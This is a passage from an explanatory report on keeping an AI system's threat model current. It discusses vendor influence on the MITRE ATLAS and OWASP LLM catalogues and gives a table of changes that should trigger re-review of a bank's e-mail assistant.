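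ATT&CK's release notes list contributors, often with their employers, and its detailed log shows changes to each entry's contributors. A researcher could use these records to check how often vendors propose threats their own products address, and whether anyone independent has confirmed those threats. OWASP could publish its ranking with and without the votes of people who work for security vendors. If the order barely changed, the concern about vendor influence on the vote would be much weaker.

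ATT&CK has limited outside oversight. In February 2026, MITRE set up a 12-person advisory council for it (MITRE, 2026). Two members come from MITRE, six from companies that sell security products or services, and the other four from a bank, a hospital group, a US government agency and a university. The council advises on matters such as methods and quality standards but has no authority over the catalogue.

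### When to reopen a threat model

A team has to respond to changes in its own system as well as in the catalogues. By the lifecycle model's criterion, the team needs to redo the analysis when a change alters who can reach the system, what they can reach or how they can reach it. Other changes may require only new tests or corrected references. The table applies this to the bank's e-mail assistant.

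| What changes | What the bank should do |
|---|---|
| The supplier replaces the model | Repeat the attack tests; the diagram can usually stay as it is |
| An engineer rewords the system prompt | Repeat the tests, and redo the analysis if the assistant will now use data or tools differently |
| The bank connects a tool or widens a permission | Redraw the diagram and review every threat that could make use of the new access |
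| The assistant starts reading a new source of documents | Find out who can write to that source and add the flow to the diagram |
| A catalogue gains an entry | Check whether the attack's preconditions exist in the system |
| A catalogue renumbers or widens an entry | Correct the reference and test whatever the old entry did not cover |
| A catalogue withdraws an entry | Find out why before removing the threat |
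| A similar system suffers an incident | Check whether the same sequence of events could happen at the bank |

Changes to the system need a review before they go live. If the bank connects a payment tool, an attacker can try to misuse it the same day. Most catalogue updates can wait for the quarterly review that Vectra AI recommends, but somebody should immediately read any report about a product the bank uses, such as MITRE's on OpenClaw.

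Keeping up with changes to ATLAS takes far less time than reviewing the whole catalogue again. If EC-Council's count of 170 includes sub-techniques, ATLAS gained 58 techniques and sub-techniques in the 11 months after September 2025, or about five a month. At ten minutes each, the bank could check the new entries in less than an hour a month, whereas checking all 170 would take about 28 hours. The bank also has to read the change log to find existing entries that MITRE has revised.

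To make this possible, the bank needs to record the catalogue, edition, identifier, title and test date for each threat. "OWASP LLM06:2025, excessive agency, tested 12 February 2026" will still make sense after the next renumbering. The bank should leave old audit reports as they are and add the new identifiers alongside, because those reports describe what it tested under the list in use at the time. It should also ask its vendors of threat-modelling and detection tools which edition of each catalogue their tools use.
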